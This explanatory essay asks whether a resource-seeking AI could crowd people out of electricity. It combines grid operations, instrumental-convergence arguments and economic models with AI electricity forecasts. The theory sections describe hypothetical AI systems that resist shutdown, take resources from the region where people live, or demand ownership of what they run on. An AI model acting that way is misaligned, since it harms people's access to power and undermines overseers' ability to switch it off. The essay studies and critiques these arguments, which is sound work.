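# Could a Resource-Seeking AI System Crowd People Out of Electricity?

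## The question and how a power grid works

A resource-seeking AI is an AI system that acquires money, computing power or energy because these help with almost any goal it might have. According to some arguments about advanced AI, a capable resource-seeking system would keep gathering resources until too little remained for people. Electricity is a good test of this argument because computers draw on the same supply as households, hospitals and factories. The claim is that AI would crowd people out of electricity, meaning that its use of electricity would leave them with less or make them pay much more.

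The claim combines two questions. The first is whether AI demand can displace human use of electricity at all. That depends on how much power is drawn by data centers (buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, among other work), how many power plants and lines exist, and the rules for sharing supply when it runs short. It doesn't depend on whether a company's board or a piece of software decided to switch the machines on. The second question is whether an AI system could cause the displacement itself, rather than the companies that build data centers and the governments that permit them. That depends heavily on who signs the contract for power, who pays the bill and who can disconnect the site. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, household bills could double because rival companies outbid everyone else for power, even if no AI system had sought any.

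### Three forms of crowding out

AI demand can crowd people out through price, through the connection queue or through physical shortage.

When crowding out works through price, people keep their electricity but pay more for it. ConsumerAffairs' *Your electric bill will probably go up in 2026* cites a US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that the average residential price will rise from 17.29 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 18.02 cents in 2026. The article attributes part of the rise to data centers and other big customers clustering in Texas and the mid-Atlantic, and more of it to spending on the grid itself.

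The connection queue affects customers who do not have a supply yet. A new site may have to wait until somebody builds more lines or power plants. A load is anything that draws power from the grid, or the amount it draws, and a large load is a single site with very high demand. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) reports that in May 2026 about 438 gigawatts (GW) of large loads were seeking a connection to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas. Data centers made up about 89% of that total. A new steelworks in Texas would compete with those requests for the same network capacity.

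In a physical shortage, the power goes off. PJM is the largest US grid operator, serving about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM (2026) reports that on August 11, 2025, it cut off about 20 megawatts (MW) of demand around Baltimore for 28 minutes after a substation failed. AI demand did not contribute to that failure, but a shortage caused by AI demand would affect people in the same way.

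### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and its unit is the watt. Energy is the amount used over a period, in watt-hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. A data center that draws 1 GW without a pause all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The average US home uses 863 kilowatt-hours a month, or 10,356 a year, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. The data center's 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year would therefore supply about 846,000 homes. The average Texas home uses more, 1,096 kilowatt-hours a month, so the same electricity would supply about 666,000 homes there.

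Comparisons of this kind are common in news reports, but they mislead when the concern is a shortage. A Texas home draws about 1.5 kilowatts on average over the year. In the hours of highest demand, when air conditioners are running everywhere, it draws about 4 kilowatts, according to Butler's rule of thumb of 250 homes to the megawatt. At such times, 1 GW supplies 250,000 homes, which is still a city's worth but well under half the number the yearly average suggests.

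The whole system has the same gap between average and peak demand. ERCOT (2026) reports that its customers used more than 488 million megawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 56 GW. But demand had already reached 85.5 GW on one afternoon in August 2023, and EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) notes a new record in July 2026. An operator needs enough plants and lines for the highest hour, and much of that equipment is little used for the rest of the year. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, describes substantial unused capacity in off-peak periods on grids around the world.

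The risk of shortage is therefore concentrated in a small number of hours. ERCOT's *MORA December 2025* (2025), a monthly outlook on whether supply will be sufficient, places the highest risk for that month between about 6 and 9 in the morning and again in the evening. A grid can have ample energy over a year and still run short on a cold morning, so when a data center uses power matters more than how much it uses in a year. A steady 1 GW load adds 1 GW to demand in the worst hour of the year. If the same site shut down for the 100 hours when supply was tightest, it would add nothing to demand in those hours and give up only 1.1% of its yearly energy.

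### Why supply must match demand at every moment

A grid operator balances supply and demand on a regional grid minute by minute. The North American grid runs on alternating current that completes 60 cycles a second, and this frequency indicates how closely supply matches demand. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency drops. The Department of Energy warns that a drop below the stable level risks permanent physical damage. Equipment disconnects itself to avoid that damage, which in the extreme case, EIA explains, causes a widespread blackout. Low frequency can force power plants offline, according to the Arizona utility TEP, and each plant lost deepens the shortfall.

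For this reason, an operator facing a serious shortage has to cut enough demand, quickly, to save the rest of the system. It cannot simply give everyone a little less power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, says its operators receive new readings of supply and demand every two seconds.

Reserves cover the surprises. They consist of generators with output to spare, and of customers ready to cut their use, that the operator can call on at short notice. The emergency manual of PJM (2026) requires fast reserves at least as large as the biggest single loss the system could suffer, such as the failure of its largest generator. At least half must come from equipment already running in step with the grid. PJM also schedules a slower reserve, available within 30 minutes, and sizes it by a formula:

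reserve = forecast peak × (typical under-forecast of demand + typical rate of sudden generator failures).

If the forecast peak were 150,000 MW, the under-forecast 2% and the failure rate 3% (round numbers for illustration), the reserve would be 7,500 MW. PJM updates both percentages every year using three years of records.

Nobody can stockpile electricity in bulk the way they can grain or oil. Batteries help for a few hours. By Butler's figures, ERCOT had 19.7 GW of them in March 2026, and the most they had ever delivered at once was 10.5 GW. Even on the generous assumption that they could all run at full output for four hours, they would hold about 79 gigawatt-hours. That would power a 1 GW data center for a little over three days, or all of ERCOT's customers at average demand for less than an hour and a half.

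Anyone who wanted to corner electricity, whether a company or an AI system, would have to hold the things that produce it or give a claim to it: fuel, power plants, supply contracts and places in the connection queue. Using electricity displaces other people only while the machines run, because the power plants and lines that serve a large load become available to others once it switches off.

### What an operator does as supply tightens

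North American grid operators use the same three levels of Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 1 to 3). NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, defines the levels, and each operator attaches its own procedures to them. PJM's manual lists the steps in their most probable order, but dispatchers can change that order.

When available capacity is getting close to expected demand, the grid operator PJM tries to warn power companies three to five days ahead so that they can postpone repairs and bring plants back into service. If it expects to need emergency measures, it declares a level 1 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 1), usually a day in advance. Customers don't notice any change at this level, but PJM has committed every available resource and is concerned about maintaining its full reserves.

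On the day, PJM recalls power it was exporting and turns to demand response programs, which pay customers to cut their use when supply is tight. Enrolled customers get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, and the cut is then mandatory. Hanson (2026) notes in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* that they are paid in advance for this commitment. He reports that on July 2, 2026, demand in PJM reached a record of about 168,000 MW while 18,100 MW of generation was out of service, and that demand response cut about 6,100 MW, or 3.6% of the peak.

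At EEA 2, the grid operator calls on further demand response and asks the public to save electricity. PJM's guide for the public describes this level as one where the operator can no longer provide its expected energy requirements but still holds its minimum reserves. PJM also orders plants to run above their normal maximum and buys emergency power from its neighbors. Butler explains that when ERCOT's fast-acting reserves fall below 3,000 MW, the Texas operator can call on customers under contract to cut their use, and that it does so before cutting off anyone against their will.

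If the shortage persists, PJM can direct data centers to run on their own generators within 15 minutes, but only if the Department of Energy has issued an emergency order allowing it. The American Public Power Association places this step after all available generation and demand response and before any reduction in voltage. Lowering the voltage on local lines by 5% makes many appliances use slightly less power, and most people never notice, but it doesn't save much. PJM's guide estimates the saving at 1,700 to 2,000 MW, but according to the manual, recent tests reduced demand by only 0.7%, which would have been less than 1,200 MW at the July 2026 peak.

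At EEA 3 the operator cannot maintain its minimum reserves, and load shedding is under way or imminent. Load shedding means deliberately cutting off customers, usually in rotation, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. PJM tells local utilities how many megawatts to drop, and they have five minutes to do it. When the cause is a general lack of capacity, only the zones that are short have to cut, in proportion to their shortfall. The utilities' plans must recognize critical users such as hospitals, police and fire stations, 911 centers and wastewater plants, along with the gas and telecommunications facilities they depend on. If the frequency falls too fast for this process, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers without an order.

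Curtailment means ordering or paying a particular customer to use less power for a time, as in demand response or an order to switch to backup generators. Load shedding is broader and usually cuts off everyone on a circuit, so operators leave it until last. Regions differ in how far the law lets operators curtail data centers before cutting power to homes.

AI demand can raise the chance that an operator reaches EEA 3, but several thousand megawatts of other measures normally come before the first household loses power. The exception is a sudden local fault like the one near Baltimore, where PJM had used all the demand response in the area and still had to cut some customers off. The operator's dispatchers decide when to move to the next step in this sequence, and a large customer has no say, whether people or an AI system run it.

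### Connection agreements and backup generation

A connection agreement is a contract that lets a site draw power from the grid, up to a set limit. Under a firm agreement, the site can count on its full amount in normal conditions, while a non-firm agreement usually gives faster access in exchange for some limits on use. The IEA estimates that non-firm agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in queues worldwide. The stalled projects include new power plants and storage as well as data centers.

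On-site backup generators, most often diesel, keep a data center running when its grid supply fails. In a shortage, switching to them can free grid power for other customers without stopping the computers, but environmental rules restrict their use, so PJM needs the federal order. PJM warned data centers to prepare for such a switch on the evening of July 2, 2026, though Hanson reports that it never had to carry it out. The same generators would let a data center keep computing while the homes around it were blacked out, for as long as its fuel lasted.

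## Arguments and economic models of AI competing for electricity

Two separate bodies of theory support the idea that AI could leave people short of electricity. According to the first, a capable AI system would have reason to gather resources whatever its goal, so it might try to obtain electricity for itself. The second comes from economics and doesn't depend on what an AI system wants. In this theory, companies buy power for their computers because computing earns money, and customers with less to spend get less power.

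### Why almost any goal favors more resources

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal could behave harmfully unless its designers took great care. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to acquire "space, time, free energy and matter", because more of these would help with chess, as with almost any other goal. Free energy is energy that can do work, and electricity is a convenient form of it.

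Omohundro assumes a system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. He defends this with a theorem from economics. To avoid wasting resources because of inconsistent preferences, an agent has to act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score, its utility function. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, wasting time and energy without being better off by its own standards. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove its own inconsistencies until it acts as if it were maximizing such a score. The score gives no weight to people's needs unless the designers include them.

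The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not care about people. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom warns against picturing these aims as urges, since people can pursue an aim, such as filing a tax return, only because it keeps them out of trouble.

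In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that power being useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of his own goals, he points out, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. And even if many agents would pursue some power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity. The same applies to electricity. A system that buys another hour of computing is acquiring a resource, but it would have to value computing far more, and people far less, before it accepted blackouts in exchange for more computing.

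Defenders of the argument reply that training can produce goals its designers never intended. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad answers that such cases come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused, citing the harm. This is thin evidence, because it shows that the model could recognize an obvious wrong in conversation but gives little indication of how a system would act during a long task with access to real resources.

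### An agent that takes whatever pays for itself

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's reasoning into a mathematical model. The model divides a universe into regions, one of which can stand for the place where people live. In each region, an agent can take actions that use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it always finds the best possible plan.

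The model depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it borrows and yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later give back more. Suppose such a plan in the human region would supply what the agent needs for a better outcome elsewhere. Let *u* be the best outcome it can reach elsewhere without those resources, *v* the outcome it can reach with them, and Δ the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to its utility. Every optimal plan then takes resources from the human region if

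v − u > Δ.

If the resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by 40 points, from 60 to 100, and the fate of the human region is worth at most 30 points to it, the agent takes them. If the region's fate could be worth 50 points, the theorem no longer guarantees this. If the agent doesn't care about the region at all, Δ is zero, so any gain is enough.

In a toy version, each region is a string of bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by burning a bit and uses one to flip a bit, and its goal is to have as many ones as possible in the regions it values. If it places no value on the human region and enough zeros remain elsewhere, it burns all of the human region's bits or all but one. If it does value the human region, its inhabitants are still not protected, because the agent rearranges the region to suit its own values.

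Critics of Omohundro had objected that resources are too abundant to fight over and that intelligent agents would rather trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to the first objection that an agent with a richer source elsewhere still has reason to use the one at hand. They estimate that each square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours. On trade, they find that the agent cooperates only as long as it gains more by cooperating than by taking. They grant that trade would probably be the easiest course unless the agent were much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

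That concession matters for electricity because buying it is currently the easy way to get it. Taking it by other means would count as a "cheap lunch" only if the plan still produced a net gain after people had tried to disconnect the site, and the theorem doesn't estimate how much their attempts would reduce that gain. The agent in the model is also practically omniscient and stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their result may have little bearing on what an algorithm with limited abilities would find.

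### Theorems about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what optimal behavior looks like across many possible goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. A reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, stands for a goal. They define the power of a state *s* as

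POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onward if it acts optimally, R(s) is the reward in *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

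Turner and colleagues avoid guessing which goals are likely by taking any reward function and reshuffling which state gets which reward. If an agent can end up in any of ten final states, each with a different reward, and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown is the best ending in only one reshuffling out of ten. They prove more generally that, in many environments, most reshufflings make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. In a version of Pac-Man without its usual scoring, for example, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions.

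The proof covers optimal behavior in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that the result extends to taking resources from others, and they acknowledge that they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so real reward functions are not random reshufflings.

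Thorstad develops the last point with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. Thorstad leans toward the second answer, which would also weaken the original conclusion about shutdown.

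Other philosophers support more limited versions of the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are selected at random and still finds some biases, including toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its desires. Thorstad cites another of Gallow's arguments, that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence and shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal to different degrees. It does not defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

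The argument is therefore strongest for a very capable optimizer whose goals don't depend on people having electricity and which can take that electricity using few resources. Whether real systems will fit this description is an empirical question that these proofs can't answer.

### Comparative advantage and the problem of a shared input

The economic dispute was at first about jobs. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but he still thinks people could keep well-paid work. He compares the situation to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because an hour of the venture capitalist's time is worth more spent on deals. The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, meaning that he gives up less by doing it than the venture capitalist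 would.

On his blog, Noahpinion, Smith applies this to AI with invented numbers. In an hour's appointment, a human doctor produces $200 of value, while a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 doing the same job. But that computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would give up $1,000 of value, so the human keeps the appointment. The argument works because computing is limited and people do not need it to live, so the limit constrains AI but not people.

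Smith concedes that energy is different, because both people and AI need it. If energy were the only limit on computing, the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel, electricity or food. He compares this to what happened to horses, which lost out after motor vehicles arrived because the land and human labor they required were worth more in other uses. He adds that agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leaves nearby households short.

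Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, and he doubts that energy will be the main limit on computing. He cites Rock's Law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a more expensive factory can also produce far more computing power. Two years later, Smith reposted the essay with a new preface that put the energy problem first. He wrote that the economic danger is that AI will use up the land and energy people need, and he called for legal limits on data centers.

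A commenter, Johannes Hoefler, objected that computing might become so cheap that comparative advantage would stop mattering. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and that society's spending would keep raising the value of AI's best uses, so an AI system would always have something better to do than the least valuable jobs. This explains why people might still find work, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum level of pay.

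Matthew Barnett accepts that both sides gain when each specializes and trades in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. However, he argues that the gain may be far too small to live on, because both sides can gain even when a job pays less than the price of food.

### Fixed land and energy

Barnett's own argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

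Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

*L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land or another input that investment cannot increase, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Since AGI can do any job, running more of it has the same effect as adding workers. If labor and capital both grow by a factor *s* while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by s⁻ᶜ.

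How far the wage falls depends on *c*, the share of income that goes to the fixed input. If *c* is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital cuts the wage by half, and doubling the level of technology would make up the loss. If *c* is 0.3, the same increase cuts the wage by 87%. The direction of the effect follows from the algebra, but estimating its size requires knowing how scarce the fixed input is and how fast technology improves.

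Barnett expects AGI to speed up research, which might raise wages for many years. But he argues that progress must eventually slow, because productivity growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scarce land and energy would then push wages down. Without AGI, wages would stop falling near the level at which workers can feed themselves, but with AGI they could fall to the cost of the energy that keeps the machines running, which could be much lower.

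Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds are his personal judgment, not a result of the formula. They cover only wages, and he does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, government support or charity.

Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* with a fuller model, in which people save and firms automate tasks in order of difficulty. In their ordinary scenario, firms automate a constant fraction of tasks each period and wages rise forever. When they add a fixed input that receives 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labor is no longer scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would earn.

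Korinek and Suh count power plants as capital that people can reproduce, like factories and robots. They reserve the fixed category for things such as land, minerals and sunlight, so electricity does not fit neatly into it. They suggest that energy may be the ultimate scarcity in the long term, but investment can relieve a shortage of generating capacity over time. Barnett's pessimism about energy therefore applies much better to the distant future than to the next decade of grid planning.

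The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, studies what happens to wages when computing can do all the work that growth requires. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he finds that a worker's pay converges to the value of the computing needed to replace that worker, or stays below it in jobs that nobody chooses to automate. Pay remains above zero because computing is costly, but labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero. He also argues that AI would not leave any essential work entirely to people. Because the supply of human labor is fixed, AI would have to do more and more of that work for the economy to keep growing.

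Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He adds that this reasoning fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Electricity is one example, since a town that wanted to live as it did in 2020 would still need it.

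### Households and a data center bidding for a fixed supply

A small example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a town has 1,000 households and a fixed supply of 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a month. Each household spends $150 a month on electricity whatever it costs, everyone pays the same price, and the price settles where all the electricity is sold. If households together spend *H*, a data center spends *D* and the supply is *S*, then

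price = (H + D)/S, and the households' share = H/(H + D).

Without the data center, the price is $150 per MWh, or 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), and each household gets 1,000 kWh. If the data center spends as much as all the households together, the price doubles and the households lose half their electricity. If it spends nine times as much, they lose 90%.

| Situation | Price per MWh | Each household gets | Data center gets |
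|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $150 | 1,000 kWh | 0 |
| Data center spends $150,000 a month | $300 | 500 kWh | 500 MWh |
| Data center spends $1.35 million | $1,500 | 100 kWh | 900 MWh |
| The same, but new plants can supply power at $200 per MWh | $200 | 750 kWh | 6,750 MWh |
| The same with fixed supply, but $300,000 of the data center's budget goes to households for electricity | $1,500 | 300 kWh | 700 MWh |
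| The same with fixed supply, but 800 MWh is reserved for households at the old price | $150 for households, $6,750 for the data center | 800 kWh | 200 MWh |

Real households cut back little when prices rise, because they still need refrigerators and heating, so their spending goes up instead of staying constant. If each household in the town bought 800 kWh regardless of price, a data center spending $150,000 would get the remaining 200 MWh at $750 per MWh, and each household's bill would rise from $150 to $600. The crowding out would then mainly cost households money, and poorer households would feel it first.

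Household budgets also depend on wages, which is where the dispute between Smith and Barnett comes in. By Restrepo's rule, a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job. Split that cost into the electricity the machine uses, *e*, at price *p*, and the rent for its chips, *r*. The highest possible wage is then

w = e × p + r,

and the electricity that this wage can buy is

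w/p = e + r/p.

Suppose a machine needs 50 kWh to do a month of a person's work, and electricity costs $1,500 per MWh. If the chips rent for $3,000 a month, the worker can earn up to $3,075, enough to buy 2,050 kWh. If chip rent falls to $30, the highest wage is $105, which buys 70 kWh. As the rent approaches zero, the most the worker can afford approaches 50 kWh a month, whatever the price of electricity, while the average US home uses 863 kWh a month.

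Smith in effect assumes that chips will stay scarce and their rent high, while Barnett expects the scarcity to shift to land and energy in the long run. Both could be right about different periods, and changes in the chip market would give some warning of that shift.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Of the example's assumptions, a fixed supply does the most harm and is the least realistic over several years. If anyone can build new plants that sell power profitably at $200 per MWh, the price cannot stay at $1,500. Households then lose a quarter of their electricity instead of nine-tenths. But the town needs seven and a half times its original supply, and households pay the higher price until the new plants and lines are ready. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the energy supply. Korinek and Suh show that if AI also automates research, technology can advance fast enough for wages to rise along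 with output. They expect fixed inputs to eventually hold back even this growth, but they do not model automated research and fixed inputs together.

Ownership can matter as much as supply. If the town's households own the power plant in equal shares, each is entitled to the income from 1 MWh a month. That income always pays for 1 MWh, however high the price goes, so a household gives up electricity only if it would rather have the money. Restrepo argues similarly on a larger scale that because people own the scarce land and energy as well as their labor, their combined income would rise even if wages did not. But combined income can rise without every household's income rising. If one family owned the plant, the other 999 households would face the price of $1,500 with their old budgets.

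Taxes and transfers can partly substitute for shared ownership. In the table, moving $300,000 a month from the data center to the households triples their electricity without adding to the supply. This depends on institutions continuing to collect and pay out the money. Barnett warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Smith worries about a future in which AI demands ownership of the resources it runs on, which would change the problem from one of distribution to one of control. A more gradual loss of human influence over governments and companies could have the same effect.

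Reserving a share of electricity for people protects them most directly. With 800 MWh set aside, each household keeps four-fifths of its electricity at the old price. The rule also creates a strong incentive to evade it, since the data center would pay $6,750 for a megawatt-hour that a household buys for $150. Smith's proposed limits on data centers are rules of this kind. Korinek and Suh study a similar policy for jobs, in which society reserves some work for people even though machines could do it. Wages can then keep growing, but society eventually gives up almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible. An electricity reserve would sacrifice much less output if household demand stayed roughly constant while the rest of the supply grew.

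### What the models leave out about real grids

A market could deprive people of electricity on a large scale, and keep doing so, only if supply stayed limited, computing earned more from each megawatt-hour than people could pay, most people owned little of what had become scarce, and governments neither redistributed income nor protected household supply. The models help identify these conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely the combination is or when it might occur. Restrepo's main results, for example, describe where the economy ends up after unlimited time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes macroeconomic models of AI as still in their infancy and focused mainly on the automation of labor.

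Real customers also do not all bid in a single market. Households usually pay a rate that changes far less often than the wholesale price, while a data center may have a contract that fixes its price for years. The town's equation uses one price for the month, so it misses the few hours when shortages are most likely. It also leaves out the network. A region might have enough power plants but lack the line to carry their output to a particular suburb, which then could not get the power however much it bid.

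The models also assume that whoever pays the most gets the electricity. But a late applicant in the connection queue may have to wait even if it would pay more than those ahead of it, and during load shedding utilities cut off circuits regardless of what each customer would pay to stay connected.

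## Forecasts of how much electricity AI will use

Whether people and computers will compete for electricity depends first on how much the computers need. Data centers of all kinds used about 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That was about 1.7% of the world's consumption that year, which IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh.

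AI-focused data centers, which hold large numbers of chips for training and running AI models, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. In its central forecast, the IEA expects electricity use to roughly double by 2030 across all data centers and more than triple at AI-focused ones. World electricity demand will also grow, reaching 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

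| | 2025 | Share of world demand | 2030 forecast | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 485 TWh | 1.7% | 950 TWh | 2.8% |
| AI-focused data centers | about 150 TWh | 0.5% | 465 TWh | 1.4% |

These forecasts imply that growth will slow. Data centers' electricity use would grow by about 14% a year to go from 485 to 950 TWh in five years. Use by AI-focused centers would grow by about 25% a year to triple in that time, half the rate of 2025. If AI-focused centers kept growing by 50% a year, they would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects from all data centers.

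The IEA expects data centers to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030. Factories, air conditioners and electric vehicles account for much of the rest. In the United States, however, data centers account for about half of the expected increase of more than 420 TWh.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

The IEA builds its forecast from shipments of servers, the computers that do a data center's work and draw most of its power. The full IEA report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), uses the computer industry's own projections for the next five years. The most important figure is shipments of accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI work. The IEA expects manufacturers to ship 2.2 times as many in 2030 as in 2025, which would add about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling.

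A forecaster can turn a number of chips into electricity with a chain of multiplications:

yearly energy = chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead × utilization × 8,760 hours.

Server overhead covers memory and the other parts around the chip. Building overhead is mostly cooling, and utilization is the average draw as a share of the maximum. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy preparing a data center forecast for PJM, published draft assumptions in August. A chip draws 700 watts, the rest of the server adds 84%, and the building adds 10% to that. Each chip therefore accounts for

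700 × 1.84 × 1.1 = 1,417 watts.

A million such chips running at full power all year would use 12.4 TWh. At 70% utilization, they would use 8.7 TWh.

Utilization can change a forecast a great deal, and it is hard to observe from outside. Servers rated at 20 GW in total would use 175 TWh a year if they ran nonstop at that power. That is more than half the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects from AI-focused data centers over five years, so a lot of new servers must run well below their rating or replace older ones. Building overhead, which includes cooling, also varies. Spencer and Singh put it at 10 to 20% in the best large data centers and 50 to 70% in older ones, and owners can do little to change it once they have built a site.

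Charles River Associates also estimates how many chips customers will want. In its estimate, the average notable AI model takes 1.4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and one chip performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second and sits idle 10% of the time. Training the model would then take 4.4 million chip-hours and 6.2 gigawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 600 average US homes use in a year. The consultancy assumes that this final training run is a tenth of the computing needed to develop a model. For 170 models a year, the total comes to about 10.5 terawatt-hours. If the chips worked at half the assumed speed, the total would double.

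The consultancy forecasts everyday use of AI by multiplying the number of users by how much each one uses. It assumes that adoption follows the same curve as internet adoption, only faster, and that electricity demand from everyday use grows 75% a year until 2032 and 6% a year after that. It also expects demand from training to shrink after 2032, as developers run out of public data and turn to smaller models. Together these assumptions cut the growth of national data center demand from 17% a year to 3%, before accounting for any limits on supply.

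Both assumptions are open to doubt. Spencer and Singh point out that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can run continuously with nobody waiting for an answer. If they do, the number of people online would not limit demand.

AI is becoming more energy-efficient, but so far growth in use has outpaced the savings. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold drop for its typical text prompt in the 12 months to May 2025. However, generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

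In the IEA's view, growth is limited by how quickly companies can build. AI chips need a special kind of memory, and current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years. Money is another limit, because an advanced data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds, so a loss of investor confidence would slow construction. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

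The agency's highest scenario in 2025 had data center demand tripling by 2030. Spencer and Singh now expect demand to stay closer to the central forecast until then, even in a strong boom, but they see a greater chance of faster growth afterward, as the bottlenecks ease.

### Concentration in Virginia and the rest of PJM

A 3% share of world demand is a poor guide to the load on any one grid, because data centers cluster. In *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, Mooney (2025) estimated for PJM that its region had about 40% of the country's data centers. Utilities' records in an accuracy review by PJM (2026) show about 8,200 MW of data center load at the July 2025 peak. Of this, 5,563 MW, or 68%, was in the utility Dominion's zone, which is mostly in Virginia. PJM expects that share to fall to about 36% by 2030 as companies build elsewhere in the region.

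Mooney concluded that the evidence supported up to about 30 GW of data center growth in PJM between 2025 and 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's forecast that data centers in the whole United States will add only about 210 TWh to annual electricity use. Running nonstop, 30 GW of data centers would use 263 TWh a year. Even at 70% utilization, PJM would account for nearly nine-tenths of the national increase. Either the upper figure for PJM is too high, or the IEA's central forecast for the United States is too low.

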